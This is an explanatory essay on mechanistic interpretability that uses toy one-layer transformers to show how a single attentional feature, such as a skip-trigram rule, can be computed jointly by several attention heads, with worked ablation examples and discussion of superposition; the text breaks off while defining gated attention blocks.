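# Toy models of single features computed jointly by several attention heads

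## Attention heads and what it means for several to share one feature

Nearly all current language models are transformers, a kind of neural network. A transformer takes text split into tokens (words or pieces of words) and scores every token in its vocabulary by how likely it is to come next. Attention heads are the parts that carry information from earlier positions in the text to later ones, and a large model has thousands of them. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to work out what computations a trained network performs, often study heads one at a time and attribute a job to each, such as copying names or retrieving information from the previous token.

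This way of working assumes that each job belongs to one head, which is not always true. In some small transformers trained on artificial tasks, two or more heads jointly compute a single relation between tokens, and none of them does so alone. Whether heads in large language models do the same is unsettled. In *HeadVis*, a paper from the AI company Anthropic, Luger, Kamath and colleagues (2026) suspect that they do but have no confirmed example. The small transformers, called toy models, are useful because a researcher can inspect every weight. The simplest have one layer of attention heads and very little else.

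### From tokens to logits

Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) worked out the algebra of such a network in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*. They left out the layers of neurons (MLP layers) that alternate with attention in a full transformer, and they describe this omission as a major weakness of the work. They also ignored biases and normalisation, which matter much less here.

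An embedding matrix $W_E$ turns the token $t_i$ at position $i$ into a vector $x_i = W_E t_i$. The residual stream at that position starts as this vector, and every later part of the network adds its output to the stream. Most of the models in the 2021 paper have 12 heads of width 64 and a residual stream of 12 × 64 = 768 numbers.

Each head compares the position it writes to, the destination, with every position it can read from, the sources. The sources are the destination itself and everything before it. The head's QK circuit, a matrix $W_{QK}$, produces one score per pair:

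$$s_{ij} = x_i^{T}\, W_{QK}\, x_j$$

A softmax then exponentiates the scores for one destination and divides each by their total. The resulting weights $A_{ij}$ are positive and sum to 1, and they make up the head's attention pattern. A second matrix, the OV circuit $W_{OV}$, determines what each source contributes once the head attends to it. The head adds the weighted average of these contributions to the residual stream at the destination. All heads in the layer do this in parallel, so the state after the layer is

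$$x_i' = x_i + \sum_{h} \sum_{j \le i} A^{h}_{ij}\, W^{h}_{OV}\, x_j$$

Textbooks usually stack the heads' results end to end and multiply the stack by one large matrix. Cutting that matrix into one block per head gives exactly this sum.

Finally an unembedding matrix $W_U$ converts the state into one score per vocabulary token, the logits, and another softmax turns the logits into probabilities. Written out from tokens to logits, the whole network is

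$$\text{logits}_i = W_U W_E\, t_i + \sum_{h} \sum_{j \le i} A^{h}_{ij}\, W_U W^{h}_{OV} W_E\, t_j$$

The term before the sum is the direct path. It depends only on the current token, so it can only encode which tokens tend to follow which ("Obama" after "Barack"). Everything that depends on earlier text comes from the heads. Each head adds a separate number to a given logit, and we can read these numbers off individually. If we record the attention patterns and hold them fixed, the logits are a linear function of the tokens. The only nonlinearity inside the network is the softmax that produces the patterns.

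A head's width, $d_{head}$, also limits how much information it can move. The OV circuit is a product of two matrices. In a head of width 64, the first maps the 768 numbers of the residual stream to 64, and the second maps those 64 back to 768. The rank of the OV circuit therefore can't exceed $d_{head}$, and the same limit applies to the QK circuit. Because of the limit on the OV circuit, a head of width 64 can move at most 64 independent directions of information from one position to another.

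### One rule in one head

The natural unit of behaviour in a one-layer model is the skip-trigram, a rule of the form [A] … [B] → [C], meaning that if A occurred earlier and the current token is B, the model predicts C. For example, [keep] … [in] → [mind] applies to the text "keep this fact in". Suppose the vocabulary has 100 tokens and the direct path gives all of them a logit of 0, so "mind" starts with a probability of 1%.

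The QK circuit gives "in" a score of 4 with "keep" and 0 with each of the other three tokens in the text. The softmax puts a weight of $e^4/(e^4+3) = 54.6/57.6 \approx 0.948$ on "keep". The OV circuit maps "keep" to +10 on the logit of "mind" and writes nothing for the other tokens. The head therefore adds 9.48 to the logit of "mind", which raises its probability from 1% to about 99%.

A head's attention weights must sum to 1, so it cannot attend to nothing. If the present token were "at" and all four scores were 0, "keep" would still get a quarter of the attention and "mind" would still gain 2.5. A head can avoid this by giving a high score to a token from which it writes nothing. But the same mechanism lets an unrelated token switch a rule off. If the original text had a fifth token with a score of 8 and no output, the weight on "keep" would drop to 0.018 and "mind" would gain only 0.18.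 A table of skip-trigrams therefore only approximates what a head does.

The other complication is that a head handles the three tokens of a rule in two separate steps. The QK circuit depends on A and B, the OV circuit depends on A and C, and no part of the head depends on both B and C. Elhage and colleagues point out that a head that raises both "keep … in mind" and "keep … at bay" must therefore also raise "keep … in bay" and "keep … at mind". They frequently found such errors in trained one-layer models. Adding a second head is one way to avoid them.

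### Four arrangements of two heads

An attentional feature is one meaningful relation between token positions. It consists of a condition on where information moves, together with the information that moves. The term comes from Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2023), where Adam Jermyn, Chris Olah and Tom Henighan used it for relationships between pairs of tokens that correspond to linear combinations of heads, with skip-trigrams as their working example. Luger and colleagues expect a typical attentional feature to look much like an attention head, perhaps with a different width, so a feature is roughly what a head would be if every head did exactly one thing.

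Here, a feature is shared if its computation needs two or more heads. The usual test is ablation, which means setting one head's output to zero, running the model again, and checking whether the right token still has the highest logit. People say that heads "share" work in several different situations, and ablation gives different results in each. The examples below round attention weights to 1 where a rule applies and 0 where it does not.

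Suppose both heads carry the whole rule [keep] … [in] → [mind], each adding 10 to "mind". If we remove one head, the other still adds 10, which gives "mind" a probability above 99%. The prediction is lost only if we remove both. These heads are redundant, and the feature isn't shared, because either head is enough on its own. Redundancy also makes weights hard to interpret because, as Elhage and colleagues note, a head may have a weight of zero for some pair of tokens only because another head already does that job.

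The two heads can also divide a list of rules between them. Head 1 attends from "in" to "keep" and adds 10 to "mind", while head 2 attends from "at" to "keep" and adds 10 to "bay". This removes the erroneous "in bay" and "at mind". Ablating head 1 destroys only the first rule and ablating head 2 destroys only the second, so each feature needs only one head even though the layer needs both.

The two heads share a feature in the full sense if both attend from "at" to "keep" and each writes something ambiguous, so that only the sum picks out the answer. Suppose head 1 adds 5 to "bay" and 5 to "mind", while head 2 adds 5 to "bay" and 5 to "touch". The totals are 10 for "bay" and 5 for each of the others, so "bay" gets a probability of about 98%. Without head 1, "bay" and "touch" tie at 38% each, and without head 2, "bay" ties with "mind". Ablation shows only that this particular network needs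 both heads, since a single head that added 10 to "bay" would have done as well.

*Emergence of Minimal Circuits for Indirect Object Identification in Attention-Only Transformers* (2026) describes models trained to complete sentences such as "John and Mary went to the store. John gave a bottle of milk to" with the name that occurred only once. A model with one layer of two heads solved the task perfectly, and its heads specialised into an additive and a contrastive part that jointly produce the answer. A model with two layers of one head each did about as well.

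The remaining case is superposition. In the strict sense used in *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022), a network is in superposition when it represents more features than it has dimensions. Each feature gets its own direction, and the directions are almost orthogonal. When one feature is active, the others therefore seem slightly active too, which is called interference. Superposition works well when features are sparse, meaning that each is rarely active, because two interfering features then seldom occur together. It also needs a nonlinearity to filter out the small errors. Elhage, Hume and colleagues trained small networks to store five features in two dimensions. The networks kept only the two most important features when features were dense, but stored more when features were sparse and the output passed through a ReLU, a function that sets negative numbers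 to zero. Purely linear networks never stored more than two.

A version with heads uses two heads of width 1, each of which can send only a single number, to implement four rules: [France] … [speak] → [French], and the same for Spain, Italy and Poland. Both heads attend from "speak" to whichever country the text mentions. A positive signal from head 1 adds 5 to "French" and "Spanish" and subtracts 5 from "Italian" and "Polish". A positive signal from head 2 adds 5 to "French" and "Italian" and subtracts 5 from the other two. Negative signals do the opposite.

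| Country in the text | Head 1 | Head 2 | French | Spanish | Italian | Polish |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| France | +1 | +1 | 10 | 0 | 0 | −10 |
| Spain | +1 | −1 | 0 | 10 | −10 | 0 |
| Italy | −1 | +1 | 0 | −10 | 10 | 0 |
| Poland | −1 | −1 | −10 | 0 | 0 | 10 |

Two dimensions carry four features, and the right language wins every time. The cost appears when a text mentions both France and Poland: each head splits its attention between them, the signals cancel, and the model predicts nothing. If each country turns up independently in one text out of a hundred, only 1% of the texts that mention France suffer from this. (Two dimensions have no room for a third nearly orthogonal direction, so the example uses exact opposites. The ReLU networks of the 2022 paper also began with opposite pairs as sparsity rose. In spaces of many dimensions the supply of nearly orthogonal directions grows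 exponentially.)

Ablating either head breaks all four rules. Without head 2, a text about France gives "French" and "Spanish" 5 each, and the other three countries end in similar ties. Superposition alone doesn't guarantee that every rule will depend on both heads. If head 1 instead sends +1 for France and −1 for Poland, and head 2 sends +1 for Spain and −1 for Italy, suitable output weights (head 1 adds 10 to "French" and subtracts 10 from "Polish", and so on) keep every number in the language columns the same. There are still four features in two dimensions, but ablating head 1 now breaks only the rules for France and Poland. So features can be in superposition without any of them spanning two heads, and a feature can be shared without superposition, as in the "bay" example.

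### Reading an ablation

Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, distinguish three ways that several components can contribute to one result. In an AND gate, removing any one component destroys the effect. In an OR gate, the effect survives until all of them are removed. In what they call an ADDER gate, each removal weakens the effect. Joint heads behave like AND gates, and redundant heads behave like OR gates.

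In a one-layer model, however, the heads' outputs are simply added together. Whether the heads act as an AND or an OR depends on how their sum compares with the competing logits. Suppose two heads each add 5 to the correct token's logit. If the highest competing logit is 3, either head is enough and the pair looks redundant. If it is 7, both are needed and the pair looks joint, although neither head has changed. The result of an ablation therefore depends on how the study measures the effect. Removing one head takes away 5 of the 10 that the pair adds to the logit in both cases, but accuracy is unchanged in the first case and falls to zero in the second.

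Removing heads one at a time also misses pairs in which either head alone is enough. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, explain this with two opposite experiments. The first runs the model on a normal prompt and damages a component to test whether it is necessary. The second runs the model on an altered prompt and restores a component to its normal output to test whether it is sufficient. Damaging one head at a time reveals both members of an AND pair, where both heads are needed, but neither member of an OR pair, where either is enough. Restoring one head at a time reveals both members of an OR pair but neither member of an AND pair. Chen and colleagues prove the general version and recommend combining the two experiments. The brute-force alternative is to test every subset of heads, which takes 4 runs for two heads and 4,096 for twelve, and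 is infeasible for a large model.

Deeper models add another difficulty because some contain backup heads, which do little until another head is ablated and then take over part of its function. Heimersheim and Nanda cite a measurement in which the backup made up about 70% of the lost effect, so an important head looked less than a third as important as it was. This can't happen within a single layer, because all the heads read the same residual stream at the same moment and none can respond to another's ablation. Any redundancy in a one-layer model is therefore already present before the ablation.

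Setting a head's output to zero is a slightly arbitrary choice, because zero has no special meaning for the rest of the network. A head that writes a constant amount everywhere will seem important if later steps depend on that constant. Replacing the output with its average over the data avoids this problem, and Heimersheim and Nanda consider it slightly more principled.

Ablation cannot distinguish the "bay" example from the table of countries, because removing either head breaks the rule in both. Telling them apart requires knowing how many features the heads carry and how many dimensions they have. The experimenter chooses both numbers in a toy model, but nobody knows how many features the heads of a language model carry.

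### Polysemantic heads without superposition

Many neurons respond to several unrelated concepts, which is called polysemanticity. When GPT-4 wrote short descriptions of the 307,000 neurons in the older model GPT-2, only 5,203 of the descriptions captured more than half of a neuron's variation. Superposition would explain polysemanticity, because when there are more features than neurons, some neurons must serve several features. Researchers often conclude that a component is in superposition because it does several unrelated things, but the essay *Superposition is not “just” neuron polysemanticity* argues that this confuses an observation with one of its possible explanations. The essay gives three other ways in which polysemantic neurons could arise.

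A network may have enough dimensions for all its features and still not align them with individual neurons. Training can reach a decent solution that mixes features for no good reason, or merge features that usually occur together. Mixing can also be useful for the computation. For example, a small network can multiply two numbers through the identity $xy = \tfrac{1}{4}\left[(x+y)^2 - (x-y)^2\right]$, with neurons that respond to $x+y$ and $x-y$. If we vary one input at a time, the $x+y$ neuron fires for large $x$ and also for large $y$, even though the problem has exactly two dimensions and nothing is in superposition. In cases like these, some rotation of the neurons' outputs recovers the features cleanly, which is impossible under superposition because there are more features than axes.

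The remaining two routes drop the assumption that features are directions. A network may represent some features nonlinearly, as in the essay's example of competition inside an attention head's softmax, which lets one token suppress the effect of another. Or it may memorise its data with something like a lookup on the binary digits of its inputs, without any meaningful features. The known constructions of that kind need such extreme weights that, according to the essay, training would probably never find them.

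The essay does not demonstrate polysemanticity without superposition in a real model, and it acknowledges that superposition probably causes a substantial fraction of the polysemanticity people observe. It warns that a method may appear to solve superposition when it has only undone a rotation, which is the easier problem. A footnote extends most of the argument to attention heads.

The case for polysemanticity without superposition is stronger for attention heads than for neurons, for a reason Luger and colleagues explain. A neuron's output is one number along one fixed direction. If the neuron fires for both poetry and dice, later parts of the network cannot distinguish the two without information from other neurons. A head's output has many dimensions, so the head can write the result of one rule along one direction and the result of an unrelated rule along another. Later parts of the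 network can then distinguish the two results from this head alone, which means the head can be polysemantic without superposition.

The two sources define superposition differently. Luger and colleagues use the word for any meaning that several units must carry together, so a polysemantic neuron is in superposition by definition, because it depends on other neurons to disambiguate it. In the essay, superposition requires more features than dimensions. The multiplication network is then a counterexample to Luger and colleagues' claim, because its neurons depend on one another but it has no more features than dimensions. Discussions of "attention superposition", the hypothesis that a layer holds more attentional features than it has heads by spreading them over combinations of heads, have the same ambiguity. Having more features than heads is a much weaker condition than having more features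 than dimensions. For example, if three unrelated rules each take one direction in a head of width 64, 61 directions remain free, so finding all three in one head is no evidence that any of them extends to a second head.

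## Skip-trigrams with a common first token

A head that makes both "keep … in mind" and "keep … at bay" more likely also makes "keep … in bay" more likely, because its OV circuit does not distinguish "in" from "at". In Anthropic's *Circuits Updates — May 2023* (2023), Adam Jermyn, Chris Olah and Tom Henighan turn this problem into a training task for small one-layer transformers. The data is a stream of random tokens in which certain skip-trigrams occur more often than chance. The important ones share their first token, such as `0` … `1` → `4` and `0` … `2` → `5`, where numbers stand for tokens. Once a `0` has occurred, `4` tends to follow `1` and `5` tends to follow `2`. Without an earlier `0`, any token can follow `1` or `2`.

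The embeddings and unembeddings are trivial, meaning each token has its own dimension of the residual stream. Training therefore changes only the heads, and a head's OV circuit is a table with one row per source token and one column per output token.

In *Gated Attention Blocks*, Mathwin and colleagues rebuilt the task during the summer 2023 round of MATS, a training programme for alignment researchers. Their generator draws random integers and, when the first two tokens of a rule have appeared, appends the third. One of their sequences for the rule `0` … `1` → `6` is 11, 5, 4, 2, 6, 10, 1, 0, 9, 1, 6. The rule doesn't apply to the first 1, which comes before the 0, but it does apply to the second, so a 6 follows immediately. Most of their prompts had 11 tokens, and each dataset contained three to five rules.

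### Why one head is not enough

Suppose a head gives `0` its full attention whenever the current token is `1` or `2`. It then writes the OV circuit's row of logits for `0`, which is the same in both cases. The first rule requires the logit for `4` to be higher than the logit for `5`, and the second requires the opposite. The best compromise is to raise both logits equally. With a vocabulary of 12 tokens, raising both to +5 and leaving the rest at 0 gives `4` and `5` a probability of 48% each. Anthropic calls rules of this kind OV-incoherent, meaning that several destination tokens attend to one source token but need different outputs.

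The single-head model in *Emergence of Minimal Circuits for Indirect Object Identification in Attention-Only Transformers* reached a similar deadlock, with about 50% probability on each of the two names in its prompt. Its head had a width of 8. The model that solved the task split the same 8 dimensions between two heads of width 4, so the single head did not fail for lack of dimensions.

A single head can't solve the skip-trigram task by spreading its attention over several tokens either. Adding a `0` to the text adds a term to the softmax's denominator, which shrinks all the other attention weights by the same factor. The head's output then includes a share of the fixed output for `0` and less of the output for every other token. If the head was raising the probability of `4` by attending from `1` to itself, adding a `0` lowers that probability when it should raise it.

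Neither of Anthropic's 2023 notes on the task proves that one head must fail, but the proof is short. Assume that the direct path contributes nothing and that the prediction must stay uniform in texts without a `0`. In a text of only `1`s, the head writes its row for `1`, so that row must raise all output tokens equally. If a token other than `0` comes before the `1`s, the softmax gives it at least a little weight, so its row must also raise all output tokens equally. Then only the row for `0` can affect the ranking, and it ranks `4` and `5` in the same order whether the current token is `1` or `2`.

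### The first reading

Using one head per rule solves this problem until there are more rules than heads. Jermyn, Olah and Henighan found that models could still learn the rules past that point. They drew diagrams of which tokens each head attends to and which logits it changes, and concluded that each trigram was in superposition across at least two heads. They warned that studying a single head could be misleading. The diagrams became unreadable as the number of rules grew, although the researchers saw hints of a regular geometry even in the complicated cases.

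Mathwin and colleagues illustrate how such sharing could work, with three rules in two heads. Their scheme looks like this with some convenient numbers:

| Current token | Heads that attend to `0` | Logit of `4` | Logit of `5` | Logit of `6` |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `1` | A | +10 | −10 | +6 |
| `2` | B | −10 | +10 | +6 |
| `3` | A and B | 0 | 0 | +12 |

Each head has one fixed output for `0`, and the current token decides which heads attend to it. A head that isn't needed attends to some token for which it writes nothing. The first two rules need only one head each. The third, `0` … `3` → `6`, needs both. Head A alone would predict `4` and head B alone would predict `5`, but together their contributions to `4` and `5` cancel and their contributions to `6` add up. Mathwin and colleagues also set the weights of a model of this kind by hand and needed only heads of width 1.

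If each head either attends fully to `0` or ignores it, this scheme can store one rule per non-empty combination of heads, which is 3 rules for two heads and 15 for four. Intermediate attention weights allow more combinations but shrink the margin between the right answer and the runner-up. On this reading, each rule is a pattern across the heads, which act like the digits of a code.

### A default answer and a head that cancels it

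Two months later, Tom Conerly, Jermyn and Olah reported in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates — July 2023* that they had not understood the algorithm in May. They had since worked out what a simpler model with two heads computes, and it was quite different from a code.

The first head attends from the current token to itself. It raises `4` at every `1` and `5` at every `2`, which are the right answers if a `0` has occurred, but it does this whether or not the text contains a `0`. The second head attends to `0` if the text contains one and to the current token otherwise. It writes nothing when it attends to `0`, and exactly the negative of the first head's output when it attends to the current token.

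| Current token | Earlier `0`? | First head | Second head | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `1` | yes | +5 on `4` | nothing | +5 on `4` |
| `1` | no | +5 on `4` | −5 on `4` | 0 |
| `2` | yes | +5 on `5` | nothing | +5 on `5` |
| `2` | no | +5 on `5` | −5 on `5` | 0 |

With 12 tokens in the vocabulary, a logit of +5 gives the right answer a probability of 93%, and a total of 0 leaves every token at 8.3%. The `0` token adds nothing to any logit and matters only because it draws the second head's attention away from the current token. The order of the tokens needs no separate mechanism, because a head can't attend to later tokens. At the first 1 in Mathwin and colleagues' sequence, the 0 has not yet occurred, so the two heads' outputs cancel.

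The two heads can cancel even if their attention isn't perfectly focused. Suppose the second head's QK circuit assigns the same scores as the first head's, plus a large bonus for `0`. In a text without a `0`, the heads then have identical attention patterns and opposite outputs, so the outputs cancel exactly, including any contributions from other tokens.

In 2021, Elhage and colleagues noticed heads that attend mainly to the current token and write roughly the opposite of what they read there. They suggested that these heads delete information from the residual stream, possibly only under some conditions. The second head does this when no `0` has occurred. Two heads also solve the name task by adding and cancelling in *Emergence of Minimal Circuits for Indirect Object Identification in Attention-Only Transformers*. The first head's output there is closest to the sum of the two names, and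 the second head's is closest to the right name minus the wrong one, so the wrong name largely cancels in the total. The second head also writes something along the sum, so the two heads' roles overlap somewhat.

### How many rules fit into two heads

The algorithm avoids the OV clash because both heads read the answer from the current token, which differs from rule to rule. Each additional rule adds one row to the first head's table and the negative of that row to the second head's, but the number of heads stays at two. Anthropic reports that two heads can model a large number of these skip-trigrams with zero loss, which presumably means zero loss beyond the unavoidable part from the random tokens. It was therefore a mistake to infer in May that rules must go into superposition once they outnumber the heads.

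Head dimension still limits the number of rules. If $n$ rules have $n$ different answers, and each rule adds 5 to the logit of its own answer and 0 to all others, the OV table has rank $n$, so $d_{head}$ must be at least $n$. A narrower head can still put the right answer first, for example by spacing the answers evenly around a circle in two dimensions, but the neighbouring answers then get nearly the same logit. With 8 answers, a lead of 5 over the neighbours requires a logit of about 17, and with 100 answers it requires about 2,500. The QK circuit is similarly constrained, because each current token must match itself better than it matches the others. In practice, a pair of heads of width 64 could hold 64 rules comfortably and more with increasing difficulty.

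In models that learn the task from data, according to Anthropic, the heads divide up the skip-trigrams and each takes a subset. This differs from the algorithm, where one head proposes answers and the other cancels them. The heads could, for example, swap roles from rule to rule, with the first proposing `4` after `1` and cancelling `5` after `2`, while the second cancels `4` and proposes `5`. This is possible because `1` and `2` have separate rows in both heads. Mathwin and colleagues found a less clean division in a four-head model, where one of five rules depended on all four heads. They also noticed that their heads did not consistently give the common first token full attention, but they did not investigate the mechanism further.

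If we ablate the first head in the clean algorithm, the model gets every answer wrong. If we ablate the second, it still gets every answer right in texts that contain a `0`, but in other texts it predicts `4` after every `1` with 93% confidence. The heads share the feature, since its condition ("only after a `0`") depends on the second head. But an experimenter who ran ablations only on texts where the rule applies would attribute the whole rule to the first head. Mathwin and colleagues' test has this problem, because they assign a rule to a head if the right token keeps the highest logit no matter which other heads they remove.

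### If-else rules from competition in the softmax

The second head relies on the fact that a high-scoring token can absorb a head's attention and so switch off a rule. Suppose a `0` scores $\Delta$ higher than the current token, the text contains $n$ of them, and all other tokens have negligible scores. The second head's weight on the current token is then

$$w = \frac{1}{1 + n e^{\Delta}}$$

If the first head attends entirely to the current token, the total added to the right answer is

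$$5 - 5w = 5\,\frac{n e^{\Delta}}{1 + n e^{\Delta}}$$

With $\Delta = 10$, this is 0 without a `0`, 4.9998 with one, and practically 5 with three. A table entry that added 5 for each occurrence would give 0, 5 and 15. Because the gap in scores is large, the head attends almost entirely to `0` tokens if there are any and otherwise to the current token, so the total depends on whether a `0` is present and barely on how many there are. With $\Delta = 0$, the total rises more gradually, from 0 to 2.5 to 3.75.

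More levels are possible. If tokens A, B and C score 30, 20 and 10, the head attends almost entirely to the highest-scoring one present, so it follows the rule "if A, else if B, else C". Greenspan and Wynroe (2023), in *An OV-Coherent Toy Model of Attention Head Superposition*, refer to the "if-else nature of the QK circuits" and use such orderings to recognise pairs of tokens.

If each skip-trigram adds a fixed amount to a logit, a one-layer transformer can therefore compute things that no list of skip-trigrams can. *Emergence of Minimal Circuits for Indirect Object Identification in Attention-Only Transformers* credits Shlegeris with this argument. For example, consider a rule that predicts `4` after `1` if exactly one of the tokens `8` and `9` has occurred. In a list, `8` would add some amount $a$ to the logit of `4`, and `9` would add $b$. Both $a$ and $b$ must exceed the threshold for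 predicting `4`, while $a + b$ must stay below it. This is possible only if the threshold is negative, but then the model would also predict `4` when neither token has occurred.

Two heads can together write +5 on `4` when exactly one of `8` and `9` is present. The first head attends to `9` if it is present, otherwise to `8`, and to the current token if neither is present. It writes +5 on `4` only when it attends to `8`. The second head does the same with `8` and `9` swapped. If only one of the two tokens is present, both heads attend to it and exactly one writes. If both are present, each head attends to the token for which it writes nothing.

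The same effect makes the two-head algorithm easy to miss in the weights. When the heads are written as lists of skip-trigrams, the first contains `1` … `1` → `4` with +5, and the second contains the same trigram with −5. These sum to zero, and no entry for `0` has any output. Someone who only added up the entries would conclude that the model cannot do the task. Elhage and colleagues mention in a footnote that a head's attention to one token depends on the scores of all the others, but their main text treats skip-trigrams as readable from the weights.

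### Replacing the first head with the direct path

This toy model needs two heads only because its embeddings are trivial. Neither 2023 note works through the case of nontrivial embeddings, so the calculation below uses the general formula for one-layer models and is not a published result.

The first head always attends to the current token $t_i$. Its contribution to the logits is therefore $W_U W_{OV} W_E\, t_i$, which depends on nothing but the current token. The direct path, $W_U W_E\, t_i$, also depends only on the current token. If training can shape the matrix $D = W_U W_E$, it can store the default answers there, with +5 on `4` in the entry for `1` and +5 on `5` in the entry for `2`. One head is then enough. It attends to `0` if there is one and to the current token otherwise, and at the current token it writes $-D\,t_i$. With the weight $w$ from above, the logits are

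$$D\,t_i - w\,D\,t_i = (1 - w)\,D\,t_i$$

This is the same result as with two heads. It doesn't contradict the proof that one head fails, because that proof assumes the direct path contributes nothing.

In the toy model, $D$ is fixed. It is zero if input and output tokens have separate dimensions. If they share dimensions, it only raises the logit of the token that has just occurred. Neither version can store the default answers, so a head has to store them.

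A language model does train its embeddings, so its direct path can store default answers. The rank of $D$ can be as large as the width of the residual stream, which is many times the width of a head, so $D$ can store many more default answers than a head can. The embedding matrices also serve every other part of the network, which constrains $D$ somewhat. The same rule could therefore be implemented as an ordinary bigram and one head that suppresses it unless the right token has occurred. In that case, ablation would show one head involved instead of two.

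### Whether this is superposition

Once they understood the algorithm, Conerly, Jermyn and Olah were no longer sure that "attention head superposition" was the best name for it, at least in the strict sense of "features as directions in activation space". They don't explain why in their note, but the algorithm suggests some reasons. Features in superposition interfere with one another, whereas these rules need not interfere if the heads are wide enough. The cancellation occurs within a single rule, between its default answer and its condition, and the computation relies on it.

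Greenspan and Wynroe attribute a more specific argument to the July note: the two heads had separate tasks, so the example was more like building a high-level feature out of low-level ones than like superimposing a feature on several heads. This is a reasonable description of the clean algorithm, but it fits the trained models less well, since the July note itself says that their heads did not separate in this way.

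A comment on Greenspan and Wynroe's post calls the episode a cautionary tale, because a model may spread a computation over its components in an unexpected way without using any approximate, overcrowded representation, and the researcher may not have understood the algorithm yet. The commenter speculates that the May authors went wrong because they kept treating a one-layer model as a set of skip-trigrams. Two heads that implement dozens of skip-trigrams look overcrowded if each trigram is counted separately, but the same behavior can be described with only as many operations as there are heads: propose an answer, then cancel it unless `0` has occurred.

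The same three researchers at Anthropic still used the name in January 2024, when they published a further note on toy models titled "Further investigation of attention superposition".

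## How many heads carry each skip-trigram

In trained models, skip-trigrams are divided among the heads, but sometimes several heads share one. *Gated Attention Blocks*, by Mathwin, Akar and Sharkey, counts the heads that carry each skip-trigram, then tries to rebuild the layer so that each skip-trigram needs only one head.

### Counting heads by ablation

The main model has one layer of four heads and five rules, `0` … `1` → `6`, `0` … `2` → `7` and so on up to `0` … `5` → `10`. The dataset contains 100,000 prompts of 11 tokens each. A head counts as encoding a rule if the right answer keeps the highest logit whichever combination of the other heads the researchers remove. The other three heads have eight combinations, including removing none, so each head needs eight runs per rule.

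Four of the five rules were each computed by a single head. The fifth, apparently `0` … `4` → `9`, needed all four heads. The researchers also trained a two-head model on three rules and a three-head model on four rules, so each model had one more rule than heads. Both models also shared rules between heads.

The test is strict because a head that gives the right answer alone still fails if the other heads can overturn it. But it only checks which token ranks first, so a tiny lead counts as much as a large one. Even if every head fails, they may not all be necessary. Suppose four heads each add 3 to the right answer's logit and the best competitor has a logit of 8. Any three heads give 9 and win, while any two give 6 and lose. No head encodes the rule by itself, yet removing any single head leaves the right answer in first place. Mathwin and colleagues describe the sharing in their models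 as AND gates, which need every input. If that description holds for the fifth rule, the rule is a shared feature in the full sense.

### One combination of heads per rule

In the study's illustration, one rule uses head A, another uses head B, and a third uses both. With the numbers used earlier, removing head B makes the model predict `4` instead of `6` after `3`, with a probability of 98%. Removing head A makes it predict `5` with the same probability. The ablation test therefore counts two heads for the rule that predicts `6` and one for each of the others.

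The same idea works for any number of heads. The construction below extends the study's example and is not a published result.

Take $H$ heads of width 1, so that the QK and OV circuits of each have rank 1. In each head, the score for a source is a number that depends on the current token multiplied by a number that depends on the source. Let the source number be 1 for `0` and 0 for every other token. A large positive number at the current token then sends the head's attention to `0`, and a large negative number sends it everywhere else. The head writes nothing from tokens other than `0`, so in a text without a `0` all the logits stay at zero, as they should. (If a text begins with `0`, the heads have nowhere else to attend at that first position. A special token at the start of every text solves this.)

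Each rule gets its own non-empty set $S$ of heads, and there are $2^H - 1$ such sets. When the current token belongs to the rule with set $T$, exactly the heads in $T$ attend to `0`. Each head in $S$ has an output weight of $1/\sqrt{|S|}$ on the answer to rule $S$, where $|S|$ is the number of heads in the set, and the other heads have a weight of 0 on it. The logit of that answer is then the number of heads that the two sets have in common, times the weight:

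$$\ell_S(T) = \frac{|S \cap T|}{\sqrt{|S|}}$$

For the right answer, $S = T$ and the logit is $\sqrt{|T|}$. Every other answer gets a smaller logit. To see why, we can write $T$ as a vector with a 1 for each head in the set and a 0 for each head outside it. This vector has length $\sqrt{|T|}$. The output weights for an answer form a vector of length 1, and the logit is the dot product of the two vectors. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the logit can't exceed $\sqrt{|T|}$, and it equals $\sqrt{|T|}$ only if the two vectors point in the same direction. The vectors of two different sets never do, so only the right answer reaches $\sqrt{|T|}$.

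With two heads, the logits are:

| Heads that attend to `0` | Answer for {A} | Answer for {B} | Answer for {A, B} |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0 | 0.71 |
| B | 0 | 1 | 0.71 |
| A and B | 1 | 1 | 1.41 |

The square root is necessary. If all the weights were 1, the answers for {A} and {A, B} would tie whenever only head A attended to `0`.

The smallest lead in the table is 0.29, so the output weights must be about 17 times larger to give the right answer a lead of 5. Four heads can hold 15 rules with a smallest lead of 0.23, and 12 heads can hold 4,095 with a smallest lead of 0.14. The number of rules roughly doubles with each additional head, while the lead shrinks slowly. With no weight above 10, the two heads in the illustration give a lead of 4 by using negative weights, compared with 2.9 here.

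Graded attention allows more rules than there are sets of heads. With two heads, the two attention weights on `0` are the coordinates of a point, and points in different directions can stand for different rules. For example, the pairs (1, 0), (0.87, 0.5), (0.5, 0.87) and (0, 1) lie 30° apart and can hold four rules. If each answer's output weights point in the same direction as its pair, the Cauchy–Schwarz argument still applies, but the lead falls to $1 - \cos 30° = 0.13$. With ten rules it is 0.015. Two heads could hold the same 15 rules as four all-or-nothing heads, but the lead would be 0.006, and the output weights would have to be about 800 times larger instead of 22 times.

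Intermediate weights are also fragile because they depend on the rest of the text. A head that gives half of its attention to a single `0` gives two thirds to two `0`s combined. More `0`s push both (0.87, 0.5) and (0.5, 0.87) towards (1, 1), so these two rules become harder to tell apart. A head that attends either fully or not at all doesn't have this problem.

The construction may explain why the fifth rule in the trained model needed all four heads. Suppose four rules use one head each and a fifth uses $k$ heads. When the current token belongs to one of the four rules, and the fifth rule shares that rule's head, the right answer gets a logit of 1 and the fifth rule's answer gets $1/\sqrt{k}$. The right answer leads by 0.29 if the fifth rule uses two heads and by 0.5 if it uses four. When the fifth rule applies, its lead is $\sqrt{k} - 1$, which is 0.41 for two heads and 1 for four. So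 using all four heads gives the largest lead in both cases. This is weak evidence about the trained model, though. It concerns a single rule, and the trained heads often didn't give `0` their full attention, so they may have used another mechanism.

### Gates and a penalty on overlap

Mathwin and colleagues try to remove the sharing by training a new attention block to imitate the old one. The new block has twice as many heads, and each head has an additional gate that controls how much it can move between any two positions. From the residual stream, the head computes a number $q_i$ for the destination (the query gate) and a number $k_j$ for the source (the key gate). It multiplies them and clamps the result, which means that anything below 0 becomes 0 and anything above 1 becomes 1:

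$$g_{ij} = \text{clamp}(q_i k_j,\ 0,\ 1)$$

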